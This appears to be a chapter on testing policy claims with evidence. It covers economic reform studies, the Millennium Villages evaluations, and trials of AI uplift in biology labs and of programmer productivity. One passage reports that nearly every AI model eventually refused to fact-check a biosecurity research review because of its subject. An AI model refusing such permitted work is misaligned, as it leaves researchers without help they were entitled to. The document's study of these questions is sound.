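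Their country histories show that the label "reformer" fits only loosely. Ethiopia met none of their three tests of reform, yet its economy grew by 8.9% a year from 2000 to 2019, helped by public investment in infrastructure. Uganda met all three and grew by 6.3%. Nigeria adopted an adjustment programme in the 1980s, mainly to reschedule its debts, and cut spending on health and schools, whereas Williamson's list included moving money towards primary health care and primary education. The government later dropped the programme. Nigeria reformed again in the 2000s, with Okonjo-Iweala as finance minister, and growth averaged 8.1% a year from 2003 to 2006, but oil prices were rising at the same time.

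Nigeria's first programme broke one of the Washington Consensus's own rules, so supporters of the doctrine can disown it, as they can Russia's privatizations. This makes both cases hard to use in judging the doctrine.

### Forty-nine sustained reforms

Grier and Grier (2021), in *The Washington consensus works*, dealt with this by fixing a numerical definition. A reform is a large and lasting jump in an index of economic freedom, whose components roughly match Williamson's points. They found 49 such jumps in 141 countries between 1970 and 2015 and estimated the average treatment effect, the same quantity that a randomized trial estimates:

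effect after *h* years = average over the reforms of (actual income after *h* years − income without the reform after *h* years)

Economists have to estimate the last term from countries that did not reform. Grier and Grier found that the reformers were 16% richer after ten years, or about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. The effect was also significant after five years, and it remained when they changed the threshold for a reform or the estimation method.

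This definition may make the reforms look more effective than they were, because a jump counts only if it lasts, and governments are more likely to keep reforms when the economy does well. A programme that a government abandons in a slump, as Nigeria's did, can drop out of the sample. The estimate then applies only to countries that stick to their reforms. Supporters recommend sticking to them, but a government can't promise at the start that it will.

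The economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues used a similar index but set a higher threshold for reform. They summarize the results in *Do Market Reforms Cause Growth?*, published in 2026 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They looked for rises of at least two points, on an index where three to four points separate a highly regulated economy from a fairly liberal one. Thirty countries had such a rise, including Poland, India and New Zealand. Growth did not change or fell slightly in the first few years. The effect turned positive after three to five years and was substantial after ten to fifteen. Opening trade and finance raised growth sooner than privatization did.

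This delay could reconcile much of the literature, since studies that stopped after a few years would have recorded only the costs. But doubts about the index remain. One of its five parts is sound money, so a country can score as a reformer partly because its inflation has fallen, which may happen as a crisis passes. *"Economic freedom" and economic growth* traces the link between economic freedom and growth largely to a single worldwide shift towards markets around the end of the Cold War. If so, the 49 reforms provide much less evidence than 49 independent experiments would, because other changes in those years affected many of the countries at once.

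A country's average income could also rise while the poor gained nothing. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Callais and Young, 2023) matched countries whose economic freedom rose with similar countries where it did not, and found significant income gains across the whole distribution.

### Building a synthetic country

In an ordinary comparison, the economist chooses which countries to compare. *Synthetic control* leaves most of that choice to a calculation. It builds a weighted mix of other countries, called donors, that tracks the treated country before the policy, and uses this mix as the counterfactual afterwards:

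synthetic income = *w*₁ × income of donor 1 + *w*₂ × income of donor 2 + …

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A computer picks the weights that minimize the squared gaps between actual and synthetic income in the years before the policy, often along with gaps in variables such as schooling or investment. The estimated effect in any later year is actual income minus synthetic income. In this invented example, a mix of two-thirds donor A and one-third donor B fits the pre-policy years perfectly.

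| Income | Two years before | One year before | Ten years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 90 | 94 | 120 |
| Donor B | 120 | 124 | 150 |
| Synthetic country | 100 | 104 | 130 |
| Actual country | 100 | 104 | 117 |

The policy seems to have made the country 10% poorer. To judge whether luck could explain the gap, researchers run the same calculation on each comparison country, as if it had adopted the policy. If many of them show gaps that large, luck could explain the result.

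Terzi and Marrazzo, in *Big reforms, big returns?*, applied this method to 23 large reform packages between 1961 and 2000. They found little effect at first and a gain in income per person of about 6 percentage points over a decade. That is well below Grier and Grier's 16%, though both gains took years to appear. The method works less well when many countries reform at around the same time. By the late 1990s most countries had liberalized, and the few left for comparison were unusual.

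The best-known dispute concerns countries that adopted the opposite policies. Absher, Grier and Grier (2020), in *The economic consequences of durable left-populist regimes in Latin America*, built synthetic versions of four countries with left-populist governments and found that the real countries ended up, on average, over 20% poorer than the synthetic ones. One was Nicaragua under the Sandinistas, who took power in 1979 and lost the 1990 election. Synthetic Nicaragua was 54% Honduras, 23% Chile, 9% Mexico, 8% Norway and 7% the United States (the weights sum to 101% because of rounding).

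Alves, Gabor and Kvangraven (2021), in *The Washington Counterfactual*, found this comparison absurd. It takes no account of the civil war that the Contras, rebels backed by the United States, fought against the Sandinista government during the 1980s. It also includes the United States itself and Honduras, which the CIA used as a base against Nicaragua. They report that synthetic Nicaragua had an income of about $8,200 per person in 1990, compared with about $3,000 in the real country. They attribute the exercise to ideology.

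Some of these objections are weak. Norway and the United States are part of synthetic Nicaragua because giving them small weights improved the fit before 1979, which doesn't require Nicaragua to have resembled Norway. Including Honduras may even make the study understate the loss, because if the war next door also hurt the Honduran economy, synthetic Nicaragua is too poor and the real gap was larger. The authors could also say that they meant to measure the effect of a regime, including any war it provoked. They also found significant losses in Venezuela, which had no comparable war.

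But the objection about the war is correct, and a good fit before 1979 doesn't answer it. Synthetic control attributes everything that happens to the country after the starting date to the policy, unless it also happens to the donors. Nicaragua was more than 60% poorer than its synthetic version. That gap is about three times the average for the four countries, as one would expect if a war did much of the damage. A fairer comparison would give weight to other countries that had civil wars in the 1980s, such as El Salvador. Defining the question as the effect of the regime doesn't help if the answer is then used to recommend economic policies.

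The Nicaraguan case was weak evidence for the Washington Consensus anyway. Alves and colleagues identify only one of the donors, Chile, as carrying out such reforms at the time, and Chile made up less than a quarter of the mix. Discarding Nicaragua does not affect the studies of 23, 30 and 49 reforms.

### How long should a verdict wait?

An observer of a single country has almost no chance of seeing whether a reform worked. Suppose a country's growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. (Across all countries and years in Easterly's data, the figure is 6.3.) If an economist compares average growth over *n* years before and *n* years after the reform, the standard error is

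√(5²/*n* + 5²/*n*)

Multiplying this standard error by 2.8, as in a trial, gives the smallest effect that the comparison can detect with 80% power. With 49 reforming countries, the standard error is one-seventh as large as with one, provided that each country's luck is independent of the others'.

| Years before and after | Smallest detectable effect, one country (points a year) | Smallest detectable effect, 49 countries (points a year) |
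|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

A growth effect of 1.5 points a year can't be detected in any one country, even after twenty years. Across 49 countries, it could be detected within five years if it started immediately. But if growth doesn't change for four years and then rises by 1.5 points, the average gain is only 0.3 points over the first five years and 0.9 over the first ten. Economists who judged the reforms after five years could not have detected such a delayed benefit. They were also unlikely to check later because, as Easterly points out, a famous reform attracts evaluators when it is new, and they have lost interest by the time better data exist.

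Allowing more time for results is risky because supporters can always ask for another decade. Economists learned about the long delay from the data, after shorter forecasts had failed. Judged by McNamara's forecast of three to five years, the loans did fail. The later studies don't change this verdict, because they measure reforms regardless of who paid for them. They do suggest that ending extreme inflation and similar distortions helped growth, and they offer weaker evidence that the wider package did.

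Governments can now test whether the gains from new reforms are also delayed. A government starting a reform could publish the results it expects, for example no gain for three years and incomes 6% higher after ten, and say what result it would count as failure. In the meantime, it can track inflation, the black-market exchange rate and the number of firms sold to establish at least whether it has carried out the reform.

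## What happened when the big push was tried again in the Millennium Villages?

Starting in 2005, the Millennium Villages Project tried to end extreme poverty in clusters of African villages. Jeffrey Sachs and his colleagues announced numerical targets and a deadline in advance, but they did not plan a comparison with other villages, and economists have argued ever since about what the money achieved.

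The targets came from the Millennium Development Goals, which world leaders adopted at the United Nations in 2000. By 2015, for example, countries were to halve extreme poverty and cut child mortality by two-thirds from their 1990 levels. Sachs, co-author of the 1995 study of open and closed economies, directed the UN team that worked out how to reach the goals. He then led the villages project from Columbia University's Earth Institute.

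By the end of 2006 the project had 14 sites in ten countries, and ten of these, one per country, ran until 2015. According to *The Millennium Villages Project* (Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues, 2018), staff subsidized fertilizer and seed, gave out bed nets, built schools, clinics and roads, and paid community health workers. In the core villages, which had about 6,000 people per site, the project spent an average of $66 per person a year in the first five years and $25 in the next five. Governments, other donors and the villagers brought the totals to $132 and $109.

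The theory was a village version of the big push. As in the Bangladeshi cow trial, it assumed a threshold of capital above which a family can save and invest, and its income keeps growing without help. The project's designers also expected the parts of the package to reinforce one another. For example, a healthy farmer gets more out of fertilizer, and a road raises the price of the crop. If the theory was right, the gains should last after the money stopped, and the package should cost less than getting the same results from separate programmes.

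### Why was there no control group?

*Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project* (Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reports that the project's leaders gave two reasons for not randomizing. Earlier studies, often controlled trials, had already shown that the individual measures worked, so the leaders mainly wanted to find out whether they could deliver the whole package on budget. They also lacked the money to work with control villages, and especially to offer them the package later, which they saw as an ethical problem.

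Neither reason is very convincing. Trials of bed nets and fertilizer don't show that a village will keep growing after the donors leave, which was the novel part of the theory. *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?* (Clemens and Demombynes, 2010) describes earlier packages that raised doubts about whether the growth would last. In south-west China, incomes grew faster in villages that received a five-year package in the 1990s, but five years after it ended, other villages had improved just as much.

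They also estimated the cost of a proper test. Researchers would pair similar clusters of villages, toss a coin to decide which one gets the package, and survey 300 households in each cluster four times over 15 years. At $100 per household per survey, each pair would cost 300 × 2 × 4 × $100 = $240,000, or 16% of the $1.5 million the project spent on each village. About 20 pairs would be enough to detect a rise of ten percentage points in an outcome such as the vaccination rate. As for ethics, the project could never have afforded to help every African village, so some would have gone untreated whether or not anyone surveyed them.

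### Progress outside the villages

In June 2010 the project published results from five sites after three years. Its list of the "biggest impacts" at Sauri, in Kenya, included a fourfold rise in mobile phone ownership. But Kenyans everywhere were buying mobile phones. Clemens and Demombynes used national household surveys to estimate how much the surrounding countryside had changed over the same three years, and subtracted that:

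difference-in-differences = change in project villages − change in surrounding area

| Sauri, Kenya, 2005–08 | Before | After | Change | Change in surrounding area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households with a mobile phone | 10% | 40% | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| One-year-olds vaccinated against measles | 67% | 98% | +31 | +19 | +12 |
| Young children sleeping under treated bed nets | 10% | 62% | +52 | +31 | +21 |
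| Births with a skilled attendant | 51% | 46% | −5 | +7 | −12 |
| Children under two who are stunted (very short for their age) | 62% | 38% | −24 | −2 | −22 |

Clemens and Demombynes made 25 such comparisons in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria. In 18 of them, accounting for the trend in the surrounding area shrank the estimated improvement by more than five percentage points. But the estimated fall in stunting at Sauri hardly changed.

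They did not regard their estimates as rigorous, because the project villages may have differed from their surroundings in ways that affected later progress. The project's leaders had picked sites partly for local political support. Sauri, one of the villages, had also worked with foreign aid groups for 15 years. Its farmers harvested 1.9 tons of maize per hectare before the project, while farmers in the surrounding region averaged 1.25 tons even in 2007.

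The project's plan for a fuller evaluation did little to solve this. Staff would compare each site with a single cluster, which they had chosen after the project began and had no earlier data for. With ten such pairs, they could reliably detect a fall in child mortality only if it was at least 40%. The plan also covered only the first five years, which was too short to find out whether the gains would last. In 2012, project researchers published results that compared child mortality in the villages with a national trend from a different period. They withdrew that comparison after critics noticed the mismatch.

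### Finding comparison villages ten years later

Mitchell and colleagues tried to fix the design in 2015. For each country, they used old household surveys and maps of soil, climate and travel time to cities to find places that had resembled the project villages before 2006. They excluded anywhere within 10 km of a project site and selected about five comparison villages per country, making the final choice at random. They registered their methods before collecting any data, which kept them from picking villages that would make the project look good.

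Averaged across the ten sites, 30 of 40 outcomes were significantly better in the project villages, and none was significantly worse.

| Outcome in 2015 | Project villages | Comparison villages |
|---|---|---|
| People living on less than $1.25 a day | 60% | 60% |
| Farming households using mineral fertilizer | 66% | 33% |
| Births attended by skilled staff | 91% | 69% |
| Children under five with malaria | 19% | 34% |
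| Children under five who are stunted | 26% | 30% |
| Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | 62 | 85 |

The villages met ten of the 31 targets and missed 16, while the results for the other five were unclear.

Chance can't explain 30 favourable results out of 40, since a project with no effect would produce about one. The list includes four measures each of anaemia, malaria and bed nets, and critics also object that this counts the same things several times. Without those 12 measures, 20 of the remaining 28 outcomes still favour the project, nearly the same share as in the full list.

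Selection bias is a more serious worry, because matching removes only the differences recorded at the time, and nobody had recorded local political support. Mitchell and colleagues had no usable household surveys for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, so they matched on geography alone. Those three sites showed the largest benefits, perhaps because the project worked best there or because the matches were poor.

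### A comparison planned from the start

Britain's aid ministry paid £11 million for another site, in northern Ghana. IDS's *Northern Ghana Millennium Villages Impact Evaluation* (2017) records that the ministry commissioned an evaluation in 2011, before work there began. The project ran from 2012 to 2016 in 35 villages with about 27,000 people. The consultancy Itad led the evaluation, and its researchers chose 68 comparison villages at the outset and surveyed the same households every year.

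The evaluators could not assign villages at random, because the project needed a block of neighbouring villages. The project's managers also opposed giving some villages only parts of the package, so nobody could measure directly whether the parts reinforced one another.

*Aiming High and Falling Low* (Masset, García Hombrados and Acharya, 2019) reports that the project improved seven of 29 indicators. The share of births with skilled attendants rose 27 percentage points more than in the comparison villages, and the share of children sleeping under bed nets rose 39 points more. Poverty measured by income fell about 9 points, but the project had no detectable effect on poverty measured by consumption, the share of underweight children or child mortality.

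*Impact Evaluation of the SADA Millennium Villages Project in Northern Ghana* (Barnett, Masset and colleagues, 2018) also found that stunting fell and that people saved some of their extra income as goats and poultry. It found no evidence that villagers had escaped a poverty trap. Many of the new latrines were already broken or unused.

The package also cost about $10 million, while Masset and colleagues estimated that separate programmes could have achieved the same results for $4–5 million. An extra year of schooling cost $655, compared with between $5 and $91 in other studies. The comparison is rough because the other programmes ran in different places and some of their cost figures were incomplete. Gelman and colleagues reply that they know of no project that delivered the whole package for less. Still, the theory predicted that combining the programmes would save money, and the evaluators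 found no sign that it did.

### Why do the two evaluations disagree?

In their attempt to reconcile the two studies, Gelman and colleagues disclose their own involvement. Jeffrey Sachs led the project and Sonia Sachs oversaw its health work. Shira Mitchell joined in 2014 to evaluate it, with guidance from Andrew Gelman, a Columbia statistician. All four co-wrote the more favourable study.

Some of the disagreement comes from the data. Mitchell and colleagues cover ten sites after ten years, while the Ghana study covers a single site after less than five. The project spent its first two or three years building and hiring, so its effects may well have grown later. Nobody can check this at the ten sites because Mitchell and colleagues had no data from their comparison villages before 2015. The Ghana study has much better data from the start of the project, so unmeasured differences between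 villages are less likely to distort its results. Gelman and colleagues accept that such differences may explain part of the gap.

The methods differ too. The main estimates for Ghana average the effect over four yearly surveys, so a benefit that grew from 2 points to 4, 6 and 8 would appear as 5. Gelman and colleagues also object that Masset and colleagues treat statistically insignificant results as zero. They are right about child mortality. The Ghana estimate is compatible with anything from about 36 fewer deaths per 1,000 births to 45 more. That range includes the 23 fewer deaths estimated for the ten sites, so the two studies don't contradict each other on this point. But the favourable study's headline result was also a count of statistically significant results.

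The remaining disagreement is about what would have counted as success. Gelman and colleagues say the project was designed to test whether anyone could carry out such a complex programme in poor villages at low cost, and was "not designed as a test of the big push hypothesis". By that standard it did well. But in 2007 the project had called itself "a solution to extreme poverty" and said that the poorest Africans could escape it in five years. Sachs had already proposed spending $1.5 billion a year on similar villages in Kenya alone. Judged against the 2007 claims, meeting a third of the targets after ten years is a failure, even if many villagers were better off.

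Gelman and colleagues concede that the lack of a control group from the beginning was a shortcoming. Better statistical methods in 2015 could not make up for measurements that nobody took in 2005. The Ghana evaluation shows that planning a comparison was feasible, but Barnett and colleagues note that the evaluation came too late to inform a decade of spending.

### Can ten villages test a doctrine about whole economies?

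The project is a fair test of the village version of the theory. Its own evaluators reported the most telling result, which is that after ten years extreme poverty was equally common in the project and comparison villages, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Project households owned more assets, and they may have been saving for later. But if the project had pushed whole villages past a threshold, people should have started consuming more within ten years.

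The results show no sign of a spending threshold at the recommended amount. The UN team had estimated beforehand that meeting the goals would require $101–127 per person a year. Five of the ten sites received less, but two of those five, Ethiopia and Tanzania, were among the three sites with the largest benefits. Ten sites with imperfect matches can't rule out a threshold, so a supporter could still say that the push was too small.

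The villages are a much weaker test of Rosenstein-Rodan's doctrine. He wanted to employ a million workers in industries that would buy from one another, whereas a cluster of 6,000 farmers buys most of its manufactured goods from elsewhere. The project also could not build the highways, railways and supply chains that a national push would include. Its disappointing results are therefore weak evidence against such a push.

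Success would have been equally weak evidence for the big push, because of general-equilibrium effects. Farmers at ten small sites can sell surplus maize without lowering its price, but if every village got the package, the extra maize from all of them could push the price down.

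## Which AI strategy claims can be tested by experiment?

The case for the Millennium Villages rested on a chain of smaller claims, and earlier trials had tested only the first few, such as the claim that bed nets work. Most AI strategy claims also rest on a chain of smaller claims. No government can slow AI development in a random half of the world, but researchers can list the smaller claims and ask what evidence could show each one to be wrong.

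A link is easiest to test if it ends in an *intermediate outcome*, a measurable step on the supposed path from a policy to its final goal. School attendance, for example, is a supposed step between deworming pills and higher adult earnings.

### Five links in one claim

One common claim is that developers should withhold AI models that help novices build biological weapons. It depends on at least five links.

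| Link | Possible evidence | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model raises novices' ability | Give a random half of a group of novices access and compare their laboratory work | Randomized trial |
| Laboratory performance predicts real ability | Compare results across tasks, settings and kinds of people | Observation, and only in part, because nobody can recruit real attackers |
| Withholding the model cuts access | See how soon others release or rebuild something equivalent | Observation |
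| The lost benefits are smaller than the harm avoided | Give some legitimate researchers access by lottery and measure what they gain | Randomized trial for the benefits, estimates for the harm |
| Attacks become rarer | Count attacks | Perhaps none, because attacks are so rare |

Researchers have done most of their work on the first link, because it is the easiest to randomize.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

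A *human uplift study* is a trial, usually randomized, of how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. The name is slightly misleading, since access sometimes makes people worse at a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such study in a physical biology laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran it in the summer of 2025.

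The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. A lottery gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 got only the internet. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI, then worked alone for eight weeks on five standard laboratory tasks, three of which made up the core of the trial. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

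Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks pooled together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

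The researchers had expected about 19% of participants to finish the core tasks without AI and 40% to finish with it, which would have given the trial 90% power. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Like the microcredit trials, this trial is fairly good evidence against a transformative effect but weak evidence against a modest gain.

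For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people before the results came out. The group included experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Most of the experts had expected more uplift than the study found.

| | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
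|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These are medians from small groups, so the virologists' poor performance may be partly due to chance. Still, forecasters on the Social Science Prediction Platform also overestimated effects, and those with more expertise were hardly more accurate.

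### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work takes practice, which a chatbot can't supply. If so, better models will help novices only a little. But if the novices failed because the models' advice was bad, newer models should help more.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for an answer in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. One core task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used a wrong one. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method on their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task. If all 12 were among those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, about twice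 the 21% implied by the original count, which had made lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so others might have done worse even with perfect advice. But much of the failure happened at a step where a good model could have helped, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so repeating the trial with newer models may give a different result.

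Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that on biology tasks done only on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so some novices were not getting the models' best performance.

The gap between computer tasks and laboratory tasks shows why the second link matters. Participants in the eight-week trial had free use of a fully equipped laboratory, which made their work easier than a real attempt, but they worked in four-hour sessions and could not ask anyone for help, which made it harder. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more.

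Some specialists think the trial is too reassuring. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already concluded that existing models could guide motivated users to biological weapons. Both papers rest on expert judgement, and the trial gives reason to be cautious about it, because most of the experts who predicted the result overestimated the danger. But the trial doesn't refute either paper, because paid students are a poor stand-in for highly motivated attackers.

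### Does withholding work, and what does it cost?

Withholding a model achieves little if people can get something equivalent elsewhere. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether AI agents can re-create unreleased tools from limited public information. The institute built the test with the non-profit SecureBio. Secrecy offers less protection as agents get better at this. Researchers can also record how long another developer takes to release a model that matches the withheld one on the same tests.

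The evidence on lost benefits is still mostly anecdotal. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model eventually refused because of the subject, so he checked them by hand. OpenAI worked with a biosecurity start-up to have GPT-5 improve a laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. This suggests that the benefits are real, but there was no control group of scientists working without the model.

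A developer could measure the benefits of access better with little extra effort. If more approved biologists applied for a restricted model than the developer could serve at first, it could choose the first users by lottery and, a few months later, compare their work with that of the applicants still waiting. The Kenyan school trials began in much the same way. A lottery like this would show what researchers lose without the model. To compare that loss with the harm avoided, the developer would still need to estimate how many attacks the restriction prevents.

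### Programmers who would not work without AI

Another strategy claim is that governments should prepare for AI progress to speed up sharply, because AI is starting to do the research that improves AI. This argument assumes, among other things, that AI tools make skilled programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) tested that assumption. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit the use of AI.

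The developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted cuts of nearly 40%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Like the Kenyan teachers who thought flip charts were helpful, they could not tell from experience whether the tool was helping.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that this time tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, though both uncertainty ranges include zero. METR's main worry was that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and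 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

A hypothetical developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, reducing her total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If she leaves those two tasks out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 10%. Randomization still works for the tasks she submits, but their average saving understates the saving across her whole job.

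METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more developers refuse. It concluded that AI had likely made developers faster by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. It is considering several replacements for the design:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, should persuade more developers to comply.
- Fixed tasks would prevent developers from choosing what to submit, but they may not resemble ordinary work.
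- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would solve the problem of withheld tasks, but even more developers might refuse, and the trial would have less power.
- Records of real work, questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone avoid the refusals but give up the random comparison.

A later survey by METR (2026) asked people for their own estimates instead of making that comparison. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. The developers in that trial had been wrong even about the direction of AI's effect, so the survey answers are weak evidence of its size.

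### Can a trial finish before its subject is obsolete?

Economists are running many more trials of AI. In August 2026, the Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) searched two large registries for words such as "chatbot" and "machine learning" and found that the share of studies about AI had risen from one in thirty to nearly one in five in less than four years. In education, the number of papers able to measure the causal effects of generative AI in schools rose from 20 in March to 52 in November, according to Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026).

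Most of these studies will do little to test AI strategy claims. More than half the registered AI trials are about behaviour, education or labour, and many test whether a particular product works. But they have the same timing problem as the trials of biology and programming. The average registered AI trial is due to last 11.3 months, and in that time the leading companies release more than three generations of models. Publication takes even longer. A ministry may therefore learn that a tutoring program worked only after the model behind it is no longer available.

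Textbooks hardly changed while Kremer was testing them in Kenya. They also did not turn up in the control schools on their own, as AI now does. This is the problem of the contaminated control group. Suppose using an AI tutor raises a pupil's score by 10 points, and 90% of the pupils who are offered one use it. If nobody in the control group has a tutor, the two groups will differ by 9 points. If half the control pupils find a similar tutor on their phones, the groups will differ by only 4:

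measured difference = (share using AI in the treatment group − share using AI in the control group) × effect of AI

(0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4

Researchers who know what share of each group was tutored can divide the 4-point difference in results by 0.4, the difference between the shares, to recover the 10-point effect. This assumes that the tutors are equally good and help all pupils equally. But detecting a difference of 4 points takes about five times as many pupils as detecting one of 9. The Hyderabad microcredit trial had the same problem because rival lenders also served the comparison areas.

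Some comparisons are still useful when the control group also uses AI. A ministry deciding whether to buy an AI tutor needs to know how much it adds to the free chatbots that pupils already use, and researchers can measure that with a control group that uses those chatbots. But if they find no difference between the groups, they can't conclude that AI has no effect on learning.

A note from the Center for Global Development proposes several remedies for the ageing of trial results. Researchers could post results in a public registry before they write a paper, along with the exact model and its running costs, and record pilots that failed. They could add a third group that gets a cheaper version, such as one that runs on most phones, to learn what would work at full scale. Some trials can also be shorter. In Sierra Leone, researchers tested an AI mathematics programme on more than 1,700 pupils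 in eight weeks and found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. This works for outcomes that change quickly, but an eight-week trial can't measure what pupils remember years later. The note leaves open how to design trials whose results would still hold for the next model.

### Advice from people who run uplift studies

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running human uplift studies. Half the sample sizes were below about 110, and three of the 16 studies they discussed were unlikely ever to be published because of security or business secrets.

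One expert thought that people often confuse how well people use an AI model now, which a trial measures, with how well they will use it after a few years of practice, which a company wants to know when deciding on a release. Others worried that a trial covers only one route to a harmful goal, so a null result can't rule out the other routes. They also found that companies changed their models during a study without notice, and one expert saw the same model begin to refuse more requests.

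If a model changes for everyone at once, the comparison remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. Hong and colleagues accepted this and gave participants new models as they came out. Researchers could instead persuade the company to keep one version available for the whole study. That would make the result easier to interpret, but more likely to describe an obsolete model.

To deal with contamination, the experts suggested lending participants restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people would admit to cheating. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the control group's devices and later asked participants in that group whether they had used it. Four of the 76 admitted occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

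In May 2026, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues turned much of this advice into 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They ask researchers to fix the model version, check that participants follow the rules, define which people and tasks the result applies to, and let others verify the analysis. Most of this is hard to object to, but their proposal to use a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, is more debatable.

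The stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to keep its power at 80%. With the same number of participants, the biology trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would have fallen from 36% to roughly 10%. When researchers are looking for a danger, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm. The threshold makes more sense for testing a company's claim that its product helps people.

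One of the biology trial's organizers, writing for METR (2026), recommends a large trial about every six months, alongside quick automated tests of each new model. Four leading models came out while the biology trial was running, so a separate trial of each would be impractical. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building some of the automated tests, and finding people able to run it was a greater obstacle than the money. The plan depends on companies tightening a model's safeguards after its release, which they can't do once anyone can download the model. The next trials will also be harder, because the greatest danger may come from teams of experts, who are hard to recruit and whose success at something new is hard to define.

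### What does one result do to the whole claim?

If a claim needs every one of its links, its probability is the product of theirs:

probability of the claim = probability of link 1 × probability that the other links hold if link 1 does

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI doubles novices' odds of success and, if it does, a 20% chance that the other four links hold. She should then give the whole claim a 10% chance. The table shows how a trial of the first link should change that 10%, if the trial has a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none.

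| Result of the trial | Belief in the first link | Belief in the whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| No trial yet | 50% | 10% |
| Null, power of 36% | 40% | 8% |
| Null, power of 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Positive, power of 36% | 88% | 18% |
| Positive, power of 90% | 95% | 19% |

A null result from a weak trial should barely change her confidence in the claim. A null result from a strong trial would nearly rule the claim out, but even a perfect positive result can't raise her confidence above 20%, because the other links are as doubtful as before. The actual biology trial falls between the two null results. The AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks, and if she counted that, her confidence in the first link would fall to about 30%, although the group's progress on the smaller steps is evidence for the link.

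The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed reacted in a similar way. Before seeing the results, they gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate for that case was 0.7%, about double the original 0.3%, although AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The smaller increase in estimated risk is reasonable, since trained scientists and laboratory accidents could also cause an outbreak.

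A null result on novices also does not weaken other arguments for withholding a model. For example, the same model might help a trained biologist much more. The 2025 result is about models that companies have since replaced, so it should count for less in each later decision.

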